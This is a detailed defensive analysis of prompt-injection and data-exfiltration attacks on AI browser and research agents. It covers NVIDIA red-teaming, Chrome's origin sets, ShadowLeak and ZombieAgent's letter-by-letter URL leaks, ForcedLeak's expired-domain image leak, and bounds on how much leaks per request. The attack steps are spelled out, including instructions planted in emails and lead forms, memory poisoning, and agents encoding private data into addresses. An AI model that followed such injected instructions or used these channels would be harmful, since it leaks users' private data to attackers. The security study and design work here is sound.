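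The team most often faced a system prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes backed by a second model that judged inputs or outputs. It reliably defeated these defences, often by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging the agent. In one case, an agent wrote and ran a program that gave the team remote control of the agent's machine. Reviewing models tended to approve routine commands such as installing a package, which can run any code the package's author included.

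Network blocks were more effective. When an agent could connect only to a short list of destinations, the team couldn't open its own connection to the agent's machine and could act only by talking to the agent. The team had to keep the agent cooperative, get requests past output filters, and start new sessions when the agent began to refuse, which made the attacks slower and less reliable. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were also much harder to attack.

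The network block didn't cover the chat, though, and the team led agents step by step into revealing the passwords there. NVIDIA recommends keeping long-lived passwords away from the agent and issuing short-lived ones with narrow permissions when a task needs them.

NVIDIA gives no counts, so its findings don't show how often each control failed. Most of its examples are chat agents, where an attacker can read the replies and adjust. Someone attacking through a web page usually has to write the whole attack in advance and can't see the agent's replies. This makes gradual persuasion harder, and a password the agent reveals in the chat reaches the user instead of the attacker. An open network connection is therefore more useful to this attacker than it was to NVIDIA's team.

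## Chrome's separate lists of sites to read and sites to act on

Fixed domain lists suit coding agents, which mostly need the same few sites. A browser agent may need almost any site, and its user is already signed in to their mail, bank and shops. For Gemini, the agent built into Chrome, Google therefore creates a new list for each task. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls these lists Agent Origin Sets.

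An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, host name and port. The same-origin policy, a long-standing browser rule, stops scripts on one origin from reading pages on another. An agent can still move data between origins without breaking this rule, because it can read a private page on one site and type what it read into a form on another. Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can get data and where it can put it.

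### How a site gets onto a list

Google's design gives each session two sets of origins. The agent may read pages on read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome doesn't send the model content from any other origin. Before the planner (the Gemini model that chooses each step) can open a new site, or a page can send the browser to one, a gating function decides whether the site is relevant to the user's task. A variant of the User Alignment Critic, a second model that reviews the agent's actions, makes this decision. A separate rule limits the addresses the model writes itself to ones that are already public.

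The gating function never receives page content. The planner has to read pages, so any page may take it over. If the gating function read the same text, one injected instruction could make the planner propose the attacker's site and also make the gating function admit it. Withholding the pages keeps injected text from reaching the gating function directly, but a compromised planner can still influence it by proposing a site that looks relevant.

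Ordinary software enforces the lists, but a model decides which sites go on them, and it can be wrong. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study, notes that Google hasn't explained how it determines which sites are relevant or how well that decision withstands malicious input. There is some evidence that models can make this kind of decision. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on a research system that checks a browser agent's web requests against a policy, reports that current reasoning models are highly accurate at choosing the narrowest suitable policy for a task.

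### A toner order under the two sets

Suppose a user has their last toner invoice open in webmail, shares that tab with Gemini, and asks it to find the same cartridge for less and order two.

1. Sharing the tab gives the planner the text of the invoice. The webmail site isn't in the read-writable set, so the agent can't send or delete mail there.
2. The planner proposes a price comparison site. The gating function judges it relevant and admits it as read-only.
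3. The comparison page contains an advert in an iframe, a frame that shows a page from another site. The advertiser's origin has nothing to do with the task and is in neither set, so Chrome leaves the frame out of what it sends to the model. The user sees the advert, but the model never reads it or any instruction hidden in it.
4. The planner proposes the cheapest shop. The agent has to type in the shop's search box and press its buttons, so the gating function must admit the shop as read-writable. The critic reviews each action.
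5. At the payment page, Gemini stops and asks the user to approve the purchase or complete it themselves.

A hostile product review still reaches the model when the advert is hidden, because the comparison site publishes reviews on its own pages, under the same origin.

The split between reading and acting is also coarse. If the user hadn't already opened the invoice, the agent would have had to type in the webmail's search box. Typing there requires write access, which would also let the agent send mail.

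Chrome's sets allow more than the rule that Trail of Bits proposed, under which the agent couldn't have searched the web after reading the invoice. But they also let data from any readable site flow to any writable one. If the user had shared a bank statement instead of an invoice, a hostile page at the shop could include an instruction to type in the account number, and the sets would allow it.

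*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a stricter version called SOPGuard. It labels data with its origin, carries the label over to anything the agent writes using that data, and asks the user before the agent enters it on a different origin. In the paper's tests, existing agentic browsers broke the same-origin policy even without an attacker, for instance by including a frame's private content in a summary and typing the summary into the surrounding page. SOPGuard reduced violations to zero and added 2% to 6% to running time. However, shopping often involves moving data between sites. As described, SOPGuard would interrupt the toner order when the agent typed the cartridge number from the invoice into the shop's search box.

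### Sites that need the user's confirmation

Chrome has a third tier for sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals. It identifies these sites from a list and asks the user to confirm before the agent opens one. It also asks before signing in with a password from Google Password Manager, and the model never has direct access to the password.

The agent should also pause before it buys something, sends a message or takes any other action with serious consequences. This check is weaker than a site lookup because software has to recognise that a particular click completes a purchase. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and compares the mechanism to Google's safety classifiers, whose accuracy the company is still improving. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), Google's account for business customers, is more definite, describing Chrome as requiring human approval before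 any high-stakes action. A site lookup can guarantee that approval on a listed bank's site, but not for a payment button on an unlisted shop.

### What each layer stops alone

Alongside these limits, Chrome uses a classifier to check every page the agent sees for prompt injection. The classifier runs in parallel with the planner, so the planner may have read a hostile page before the classifier flags it and blocks actions based on that page. In Gemini's cloud agent, a separate product, classifiers scan content before it reaches the planner, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*.

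The User Alignment Critic reviews each action the planner proposes, using only metadata about the action. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planner. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

Suppose a hostile review on the comparison site contains an instruction for the toner agent, either to paste the invoice into a form on the attacker's site or to choose a more expensive cartridge at the shop. The table shows what would happen if only one layer worked.

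| Only working layer | Invoice sent to attacker's site | More expensive cartridge |
|---|---|---|
| Page classifier | Stopped if it recognises the instruction | Stopped if it recognises the instruction |
| User Alignment Critic | Probably stopped, since the form has nothing to do with buying toner | Probably allowed, since adding toner to the basket fits the task |
| Origin sets | Stopped, since the site is in neither set | Allowed, since the shop is read-writable |
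| Confirmations | Allowed, unless Chrome treats the form as sending a message | Stopped if the user notices the price |

The origin sets give the strongest protection in the first case, but only if the gating function has kept the attacker's site out. The gating function and the critic are variants of the same model and receive similarly limited information, so a trick that works on one may well work on the other. Wrongly admitting a site also has a longer-lasting effect than wrongly approving an action, because the critic checks each action separately while an admitted site stays open to the agent.

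In the second case, no layer is reliable, because the action happens on the right site and looks like part of the task, and the user sees only a total. A purchase cap would limit the loss, but the origin sets don't include amounts.

### What has shipped

The first release tracked only the read-writable set, as Parker acknowledged, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. That release therefore did not hide the advert, although the design includes that step.

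Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026, just as Google was introducing auto browse, the feature that lets Gemini act on pages. When they asked Gemini about a page, it read iframes from other origins. It could also enter text when the user asked, and it carried the conversation from one tab to another. Together, these capabilities could let an attacker steal data across sites or forge a user's actions, and the only barrier was the model's resistance to injection. Gemini refused to follow instructions on the page in their tests, but the researchers tried only simple attacks and warn that better ones might work. They did carry out a data theft against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode. Their April 2026 summary places Chrome with Gemini among the riskier browsers and advises users to be cautious.

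Chrome's open-source code shows more of the gating. Chromium (2025), the project on which Google builds Chrome, publishes the program that decides whether the agent may move to another page. In a version from June 2026 or earlier, it makes these checks in order:

1. If the user's employer has explicitly allowed or blocked the site, that settles it.
2. A safety list supplied with the browser can also allow or block the move.
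3. A move within the same origin goes ahead.
4. If the site is on the sensitive list, Chrome asks the user, unless they have already confirmed that site.
5. If the agent has already worked on the site, or Google's server has told it to, the move goes ahead.
6. Any other site is new. Chrome can ask Google's server or the user about it, but only if a setting is on.

That last setting is off by default, so a new site that isn't on the sensitive list opens. A "dark launch" mode checks new sites with the server and logs the results without enforcing them, a common way to measure how often a rule would interfere with users. Google can change these settings remotely, so a particular user's browser may not match the defaults.

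If an employer puts a bank on its allowed list, the agent can open the bank's site without confirmation, because Chrome checks that list first and stops there if it finds a match. If Chrome can't start the sensitive-site lookup, the code treats the site as not sensitive.

The code includes an option to black out frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, but it belongs to a screenshot method that is also off by default. In August 2026, Berschadski wrote that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to its task, but didn't distinguish sites it may read from sites it may act on. Google has meanwhile extended auto browse to more users, including paying subscribers in India on computers and Android phones in October 2026 (Kanchwala, *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*). So the sensitive-site tier is in the code and on by default, but there is no good public evidence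 that the read-only set is in use.

### Reported ways around the checks

The known attacks on Gemini in Chrome came through browser extensions. Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026) describes a flaw that let an extension with few permissions insert code into the Gemini panel and use the panel's powers, including access to local files and screenshots. Google fixed it in January 2026. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge and three other products. Origin sets are a poor defence against these attacks because they restrict what web pages can lead the agent to do, and an extension that controls the panel is already inside the part of the browser that the sets are meant to protect.

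An attacker could instead make a harmful site look necessary to the task. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a user asks a browser agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A note planted in the update says that the work can't proceed until someone clears an access review, and links to a page on another origin that grants access to a service. The agent is told to choose the default positive option there, though the user never mentioned granting access. To stop this, a gating function would have to reject the second site as irrelevant, and the critic would have to reject a click on "approve" that the planner may describe as part of the billing work. This is a harder test than an advert for an unrelated product, though the example doesn't show that Chrome would fail it.

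### The cost of asking the user

Chrome could close many of these gaps by asking the user about every new site, but users pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. Anthropic found this with its coding agent. A tier that requires confirmation therefore protects users less as more sites fall into it.

Google gave no figures in its 2025 post for how often its layers stop attacks or interrupt users. Microsoft researchers Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues measured this trade-off in a related design in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Their agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES, an earlier Microsoft system.

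FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything the agent derives from several pieces takes the strictest of their labels, so a summary of a trusted note and an untrusted email is untrusted. Ordinary software then applies two rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it, although some calls that send data can also go ahead under the first rule. If a call breaks the rules, the software blocks it or asks the user.

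If untrusted text counted as an influence as soon as the agent fetched it, almost every web task would need approval. FIDES therefore stores such text under a placeholder name that the planner can pass to tools without reading the text. A second, isolated model can answer questions about the text. The planner may also read the text itself, but every later consequential action breaks the first rule.

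PRUDENTIA uses the same labels and rules but also shows them to the planner, which can then look for a way to finish the task without breaking the rules. The planner must explain why it needs to open a placeholder before doing so. It can also ask the user to vouch for the text itself, so if an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions.

The researchers tested four agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in banking, office messaging, travel and general office work. The first agent asks for approval before every consequential action. The second applies the labels and rules but reads all text directly. The figures are averages over five runs with GPT-5.

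| Agent | Tasks completed, any number of approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks every time | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Labels and rules | 72.3% | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA needed about a seventh as many approvals as the agent that always asks, and completed more tasks. The low completion rates of strict systems such as CaMeL also depend on how approvals are counted. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier papers counted a strict system's task as failed if it needed approval, but compared it with undefended agents that could act without limit. Under the same rule, the undefended agent would complete only 35.1% of tasks here.

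The gain depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, the agent that always asks completed 72.2% of tasks, PRUDENTIA 61.4% and FIDES 56.3%. PRUDENTIA also needed more approvals than FIDES (23.8 against 7.8), though the count covers only completed tasks, which favors agents that fail more often.

WASP, the second benchmark, is closer to what Chrome's agent does. The agent has to comment on or upvote a post on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where an attacker has planted instructions in posts. An attack only had to divert the agent from its task to count as successful. Across four models, attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit, and never against PRUDENTIA. The ordinary agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, and PRUDENTIA needed none. PRUDENTIA completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent with every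 model on both sites. With o4-mini on Reddit, completion rose from 36.1% to 63.9% because the planted text no longer distracted the agent.

These tasks suit PRUDENTIA unusually well because an agent can upvote a post without reading it, whereas the toner agent has to read prices to choose a shop. The labels were also finer than anything in Chrome's design. The researchers marked the text of posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted, while an origin set treats all of Reddit as one unit. Someone has to supply such labels for each site, which is feasible for two test sites but much harder for the open web.

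No people took part in either test. The researchers counted each call that broke the rules as one approval, and assumed that a user would approve legitimate calls and stop malicious ones. Users who approve prompts without reading them would make every agent in the table less safe, though PRUDENTIA shows them fewer prompts. The rules also don't catch a planner that misunderstands the task, so some confirmations would be useful even without an attacker.

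PRUDENTIA interrupts the user less often but uses more tokens. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task cost 4 to 6 cents, roughly 4 to 10 times as much as with the labels and rules alone, because the agent has longer instructions and takes extra planning steps. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce this cost. Under a fixed token budget, an agent that asks its user less often may run out sooner.

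## ChatGPT's check of exact web addresses and the leak through repeated requests

Chrome's origin sets and the allowlists in coding agents control which sites an agent may contact. In ChatGPT, OpenAI also checks the exact address the agent is about to open, because even an agent that only reads pages sends out information with each request.

### How an address carries data

A web address names a site and usually a page on it. It can also carry extra text, such as the words someone typed into a shop's search box. The site's server receives the whole address and commonly records it in a log. If an agent requests an address on an attacker's site with private data in it, the attacker can read that data, even if no such page exists.

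OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) notes that the user may not notice the leak, because the program can make the request in the background, for instance to load an image or preview a link. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported a leak of this kind to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. According to his post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat in May 2023 by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added a first check that December, but Rehberger later found ways around it and found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it.

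### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

*ShadowLeak*, a report by the security firm Radware, describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user asks for a report on the day's emails, the agent reads the message, finds an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the mailbox, puts both in a web address on the attacker's server, and opens it.

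Early versions of the attack failed because the agent refused to send the data, or searched online for the suspicious web address instead of opening it. The version that worked made the agent encode the name and address first, so the software that handled the request received only a string that looked meaningless. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time. It closely resembles the fake meeting follow-up that OpenAI later reproduced, which worked in half of OpenAI's tests.

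ChatGPT already restricted the addresses of images in its replies, but Radware found no comparable restriction on addresses that the agent opened itself. The agent's requests also left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's employer couldn't see, block or count them on its own network, and any rate limit on them has to run at OpenAI.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT opened addresses only exactly as it had received them, without adding anything to the end. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports how Radware researcher Zvika Babo then got around this fix.

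Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a new attack that gives the agent 37 complete addresses on the attacker's site, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. To leak the word "toner", the agent opens the pages for t, o, n, e and r in turn, and the attacker reads the word from the site's log. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* explains that the ban on changing addresses had no effect because the agent never changes one.

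Requests can arrive out of order, which would scramble the text. Radware therefore gave each position its own set of addresses, so an "e" in second place has a different address from an "e" in fifth place. A block of ten characters, each a letter or digit, then needs 360 addresses.

The attack could also continue across chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using its memory, the notes it keeps about a user between chats, in a chat that had already used a connected app such as Gmail. Radware found that ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connected app afterward. If the user shared a file from the attacker, instructions in it could add rules to memory. Those rules made ChatGPT read the attacker's email and leak data before answering each message.

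Babo reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware published its account on 8 January 2026 without saying how the second fix worked.

Anthropic's Claude had a similar weakness. Willison (2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited a rule that let Claude's fetch tool open links found in pages it had already fetched. At each step, Paul's site generated a new link for each possible next letter, and Claude spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening links found in fetched pages.

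### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

OpenAI published its article on 28 January 2026, six weeks after the second fix. The article first gives two reasons why it isn't enough to let agents open links only to well-known sites. The first is that many legitimate sites have redirects, links that start on the trusted domain and forward the visitor elsewhere. A program that checks only the first domain can therefore deliver data to an attacker through a trusted site. The second is that the web is so large that a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless sites, and users would learn to click through the warnings without thinking.

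OpenAI lets an agent fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of public addresses. The index is built by a crawler, a program that visits web pages and records their addresses, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts. If the address is not in the index, OpenAI's system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. Chrome applies a similar rule to addresses that its model writes.

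The ShadowLeak web address would fail this test because it contained one employee's name and home address, so a crawler that never saw the mailbox would have had no reason to record it. The toner agent's own searches might fail too, because many shops put the search terms in the web address and nobody may have published a link to that exact search. New pages and personal links, such as a parcel's tracking link, have the same problem. Rehberger adds, from his own experience of ChatGPT, that a web address the user types into the chat is an exception and counts as safe for that session.

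OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself. The address check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop injected instructions from reaching the model.

The check also doesn't fully stop ZombieAgent's method, because an attacker can publish the pages first and wait for the crawler to record them. According to Rehberger, who described the trick in 2023, OpenAI's technical paper on the check, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges this. He notes that anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has 36 suitable pages in the index. An attacker could also use thousands of pages and teach the model what each one stands for.

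The rule works better against Paul's attack on Claude. If each page's address contains all the letters chosen so far, the crawler must have recorded about 12.4 million pages (26 + 26² + 26³ + 26⁴ + 26⁵) for the attack to be able to spell every possible five-letter name.

### How much a series of requests can leak

Let N be the number of addresses that the agent may open and the attacker can monitor, and let k be the number of requests. Each request has N possible destinations, so k requests can form Nᵏ different sequences. The attacker sees only the sequence, and two secrets that produce the same sequence look identical in the log. The log can therefore distinguish at most Nᵏ secrets. In bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, this gives:

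leak ≤ log₂(Nᵏ) = k × log₂(N)

The bound holds for any encoding the attacker and the model use. An agent that stops early can add about 0.04 bits to the leak with 37 addresses. The bound also doesn't account for timing. If the agent could choose among four distinguishable pauses before each request, each request would carry two more bits. Software could remove most of this extra leak by spacing the requests evenly.

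With ZombieAgent's 37 addresses, each request carries log₂(37) ≈ 5.2 bits. A random 16-character key made of lower-case letters and digits has 36¹⁶ possible values, or 83 bits, so the agent needs 16 requests to leak it. With 1,024 addresses, each request carries 10 bits, and it needs nine.

The table shows the largest possible leak in bits.

| Usable addresses | 1 request | 5 requests | 16 requests | 100 requests |
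|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 5.2 | 26 | 83 | 521 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 50 | 160 | 1,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 100 | 320 | 2,000 |

The leak grows in proportion to the number of requests but only with the logarithm of the number of addresses, so doubling the addresses adds one bit per request. An attacker with 1,024 pages in the index would need about a million to double the leak without sending more requests.

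An attacker therefore can't easily overcome a request cap by publishing more pages. If an operator cuts the cap from 100 requests to five, an attacker who had 37 addresses would need 37²⁰, or about 2 × 10³¹, to leak as much as before. The address check has no comparable effect on a patient attacker, because it limits the data in each request but not the number of requests.

A cap on requests is much less effective without the address check, because an agent that can write any address can put a whole document title or password in one request. Base64 holds six bits per character, so Anthropic's limit of 250 characters would still allow up to about 1,500 bits per request, or 7,500 bits over five requests. In the eBay experiment, the attacker could split the key across four requests but didn't have to. With the address check and 1,024 indexed pages, five requests carry at most 50 bits.

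### Which secrets a cap of five protects

Five is a realistic number of requests for a simple task. Anthropic's launch example for its web fetch tool, which Willison quoted, sets `max_uses` to 5. The table shows how many requests it takes to leak each kind of secret.

| Secret | Bits | Requests with 37 addresses | Requests with 1,024 addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 | 1 |
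| Six-digit login code | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 16-digit payment card number | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| 16-character key, lower-case letters and digits | 83 | 16 | 9 |
| 16-character key, upper and lower case and digits | 95 | 19 | 10 |
| 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 50 | 26 |

The attacker needs to leak only the first 15 digits of the card number, because the last is a checksum that can be calculated from them. Those 15 digits just fit under the cap if the attacker has 1,024 addresses.

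The cap protects random keys much better. After five requests with 1,024 addresses, an attacker who wants the 83-bit key still has about 7 billion candidates. That is far too many to try on a login page that locks after a few failures, but someone who holds a file encrypted with the key could feasibly test that many on their own computer. With 37 addresses, about 10¹⁷ candidates remain.

Mixed-case keys are slightly safer against ZombieAgent's method because the agent first changes every letter to lower case. A typical 16-character mixed-case key has about 13 letters, so an attacker who has received every character still has about 8,000 combinations of capitals to try.

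Short facts can leak under any request cap above zero. One request can reveal whether a mailbox mentions a job offer. If the attacker has 1,024 addresses, one request can also identify one diagnosis from a list of 1,024. Ordinary prose leaks faster than random characters if the attacker assigns a page to each common word. With 4,096 such pages, each request leaks one word.

The cap must cover more than one session. If it resets with every chat, an attacker with 37 addresses can collect the 83-bit key in four chats of five requests each. ZombieAgent's memory rules would have let the attacker do this without sending another email, as long as the agent kept track of where it had stopped. A daily cap per user would slow the leak, but a patient attacker would still get the key. The program could also keep a running total for each unfamiliar site and never reset it.

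### Forbidding repeat visits

Rehberger proposed that an agent shouldn't visit the same full address twice in a session, or that OpenAI should store each page for a few minutes and answer repeat visits from the stored copy. Either way, the attacker's server receives only one request for each address. Storing pages interferes less with ordinary tasks because the agent can still reread a page, but it may see outdated information, such as an old price.

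With 37 addresses and no repeats, the first request has 37 possible destinations, the second has 36, and so on. Five requests can form 37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33, or about 52 million, sequences, which is 25.6 bits. Allowing repeats raises this to 26.0 bits, so banning them barely reduces a short leak. The ban matters more over a long session because the agent runs out of addresses after 37 requests, which limits it to 37! sequences, or about 143 bits. Without the ban, 100 requests could leak 521 bits.

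In theory, that total is still enough to leak the 83-bit key, but not with ZombieAgent's simple code. A random 16-character key almost always contains a repeated character, and the agent can't open the same character's page twice. The attacker would need a code that changes after each request, and the model would have to apply it without mistakes.

An attacker with more pages avoids the problem. With 1,024 addresses, they can still leak about 8,770 bits per session under the ban, enough for more than a hundred such keys. The ban also wouldn't have stopped the version of ZombieAgent that uses a separate set of addresses for each position, since it opens each page only once. That version needs 576 pages for a 16-character key. The ban therefore works best alongside a low request cap, which provides most of the protection.

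### What a cap costs a research task

OpenAI promised that Deep Research would find and analyse "hundreds of online sources", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. That would be impossible with a cap of five requests. A cap of 300 would allow it, but a compromised agent that chose each request from 1,024 addresses could then leak up to 3,000 bits, or about 36 of the 83-bit keys.

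Most research tasks need only a few pages from each of many sites, so an operator could cap requests per domain. The cap should apply to the registered domain, because its owner can create any number of subdomains for free. An attacker could still buy 20 cheap domains and spread the pages across them. A separate cap for each trust tier solves this by giving all unfamiliar sites one shared allowance.

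The table compares these caps for a task that needs 300 pages. It assumes an attacker with 1,024 indexed pages on 20 unfamiliar domains.

| Cap | What the task can read | Largest leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 300 pages | 3,000 bits |
| 5 requests in total | 5 pages | 50 bits |
| 5 requests per domain | All 300, if they come from at least 60 domains | 1,000 bits |
| 20 requests in total to unfamiliar sites, no cap on listed sites | All 300, if at least 280 are on listed sites | 200 bits |

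The last row allows thorough research on established sites, but somebody has to maintain the list of those sites, and the obscure page that answers a question may be the 21st unfamiliar one. The program could then ask the user to allow more requests. Answering that once in a long task is much less tiring than seeing a warning for every new site.

Trust tiers suit this purpose better than screening decisions do, because only someone who can see the requests can receive the leak, and that is normally the site's operator. If a compromised agent spells out a key by opening articles in a large encyclopedia, the attacker learns nothing. Sites that publish visit counts or forward visitors elsewhere are exceptions and belong under the cap for unfamiliar sites.

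An operator could also start counting requests only after the agent reads something private. The agent could then read hundreds of public pages first and open the mailbox last, with only a few requests left. The toner agent has to read the invoice before it can compare prices, but it only needs to check a handful of shops. The rule fails if the agent has private information from the start. Paul's attack took the user's name, city and employer from Claude's memory of earlier chats, so with memory on, the count would have to start with the first request.

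### Filters and long leaks

With the address check, an attacker needs many requests to leak data, so a filter has many chances to detect the leak instead of one. Suppose a reviewing model flags each of these requests 10% of the time, and the program ends the session at the first flag. A leak that needs one request then goes undetected 90% of the time, one that needs nine requests 39% of the time, and one that needs 16 requests 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

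The true figures would probably be worse for the defender, because a reviewer that accepts the cover story once is likely to accept it again. Each address also looks harmless by itself. Software that counts requests can do better than a model that judges them one at a time, since 16 quick visits in a row to one unfamiliar site are unusual whatever the addresses look like. If the alarm comes halfway through, the attacker still has the first half of the data.

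How well prompt instructions prevent leaks depends heavily on their wording. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested models that hold a secret and read text asking them to send it out under some other description. A policy that forbade disclosure "in any form" cut leaks from 31.9% to zero. With a policy that named specific forbidden behaviours but lacked this general clause, the leak rate was 48.8%. A list of examples can easily omit behaviours such as spelling out a password by opening pages.

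The same researchers found no leaks in 48 valid trials on ChatGPT itself, although the underlying model leaked in up to 100% of trials when they used it directly through OpenAI's API. The result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The researchers couldn't see inside the product, so they don't say whether the address check, another filter or ChatGPT's own instructions explained the difference.

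### Stopping live requests altogether

The bound falls to zero when k is zero. OpenAI offers this as Lockdown Mode, an option for people and organisations that handle sensitive data. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker's server therefore receives no requests to log, however many pages the agent opens.

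According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be old or missing when the mode is on. Deep Research, agent mode and the shopping agents don't work, and ChatGPT can't download files or fetch images from the web. A user can turn the mode off for a single chat. It doesn't apply to Codex, and it doesn't stop a hostile stored page from giving the agent false information.

Connected apps need separate limits, because an app can send data out without opening a web page. In company-managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode leaves control of apps to the administrators. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. An app could post a whole key in a single comment on a public project page, so the address check and the request cap would both miss it.

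The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw that let attackers bypass the mode. The security firm Check Point found it in the feature that previews web pages written as code in a chat. The preview ran in a sandbox that blocked outside connections, but it allowed pop-up windows, and pages in those windows were not restricted. An attacker could use a shared chat or a prepared prompt to send the user's messages out through such a window. In the desktop app, this needed no click from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

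Rehberger had warned of a related problem with the address check. A company can build a good safeguard and still have developers who don't know about it or don't use it in their part of the product. A request cap has the same weakness. If the program counts only the pages the browsing tool opens, images, previews and pop-ups can all carry data without adding to the count.

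## Salesforce's expired trusted domain and other unsafe allowlist entries

An image request also carried the data in ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, even though the browser checked the image's domain against a list of trusted ones. Agentforce is the agent product of Salesforce, which sells software for keeping records of customers and sales prospects. Noma Security reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published its account on 25 September. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a full repost of that account on a security forum.

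### The attack, step by step

1. The attacker fills in a contact form. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its public site and saves each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer. The name, company and email fields hold 40 or 80 characters, too few for a set of instructions. The description field holds 42,000, so Noma put its text there.
2. The text sits in the company's database until an employee asks the agent about that lead. In Noma's test, the employee asked it to check the lead named "Alice Bob", answer their questions and draft an email with the results.
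3. The agent reads the description, which contains four numbered items. The first asks how many leads the company has, and the second asks what colour red and yellow make. The third asks for the leads' email addresses, with any spaces converted for use in a web address. The fourth tells the agent to end its reply with an image and to put the answer to the third question into the image's address.
4. The employee's browser displays the reply and requests the image, and the server named in the address receives the list of emails.

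Noma had asked the agent the colour question beforehand. The answer, "Orange", showed that the agent would take on requests unrelated to sales records.

The fourth step depended on the Content Security Policy, a list of the domains from which a site's pages may load images and other material. The site sends this list to each visitor's browser. Salesforce's policy for images had 22 domain entries, and the registration of one, my-salesforce-cms.com, had expired. Noma bought the domain for $5 and ran its own server there. Because the domain was on the list, the browser sent the request.

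In the eBay experiment, the allowlist stopped every leak because the attacker's domain wasn't on it. ForcedLeak passed the same kind of check because an expired domain was still on the list and anyone could buy it for $5. A request cap would not have helped, because the employee's browser made the single request after the agent had finished. A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would probably have missed the text too, because the four items contain none. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison (2025) called the flaw a classic example of his lethal trifecta.

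The same list had a second weakness, the entry \*.amazonaws.com, which matches any name ending in .amazonaws.com. Amazon assigns its cloud customers names of this form. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives the example of attacker.s3.amazonaws.com, which any customer could create. An attacker could therefore probably have rented storage from Amazon and read the data from its request log, without waiting for a registration to lapse. Recovering the expired domain, which Noma's account treats as the decisive weakness, would not have closed this route.

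### What Salesforce changed

Salesforce took back the expired domain and stopped relying on the browser's list alone. Since 8 September 2025, an administrator must approve any outside address that an agent generates or calls, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*. Agentforce replaces any unapproved address in a reply with a placeholder before the reply reaches the browser. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that this covers images, links and addresses inside page code, including those that a fake login screen would need to load its contents. As a result, agents can't link to another company's documentation or show images from its site until an administrator adds the domain.

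An entry on the approved list applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, as TechNadu notes, so a domain approved for an unrelated page is also open to the agent. Salesforce also adds addresses to each browser policy that the customer did not list, and updates them itself. The name my-salesforce-cms.com suggests that the expired domain was one of these. If so, an administrator who carefully reviewed the company's own entries would not have found it, and only Salesforce could have.

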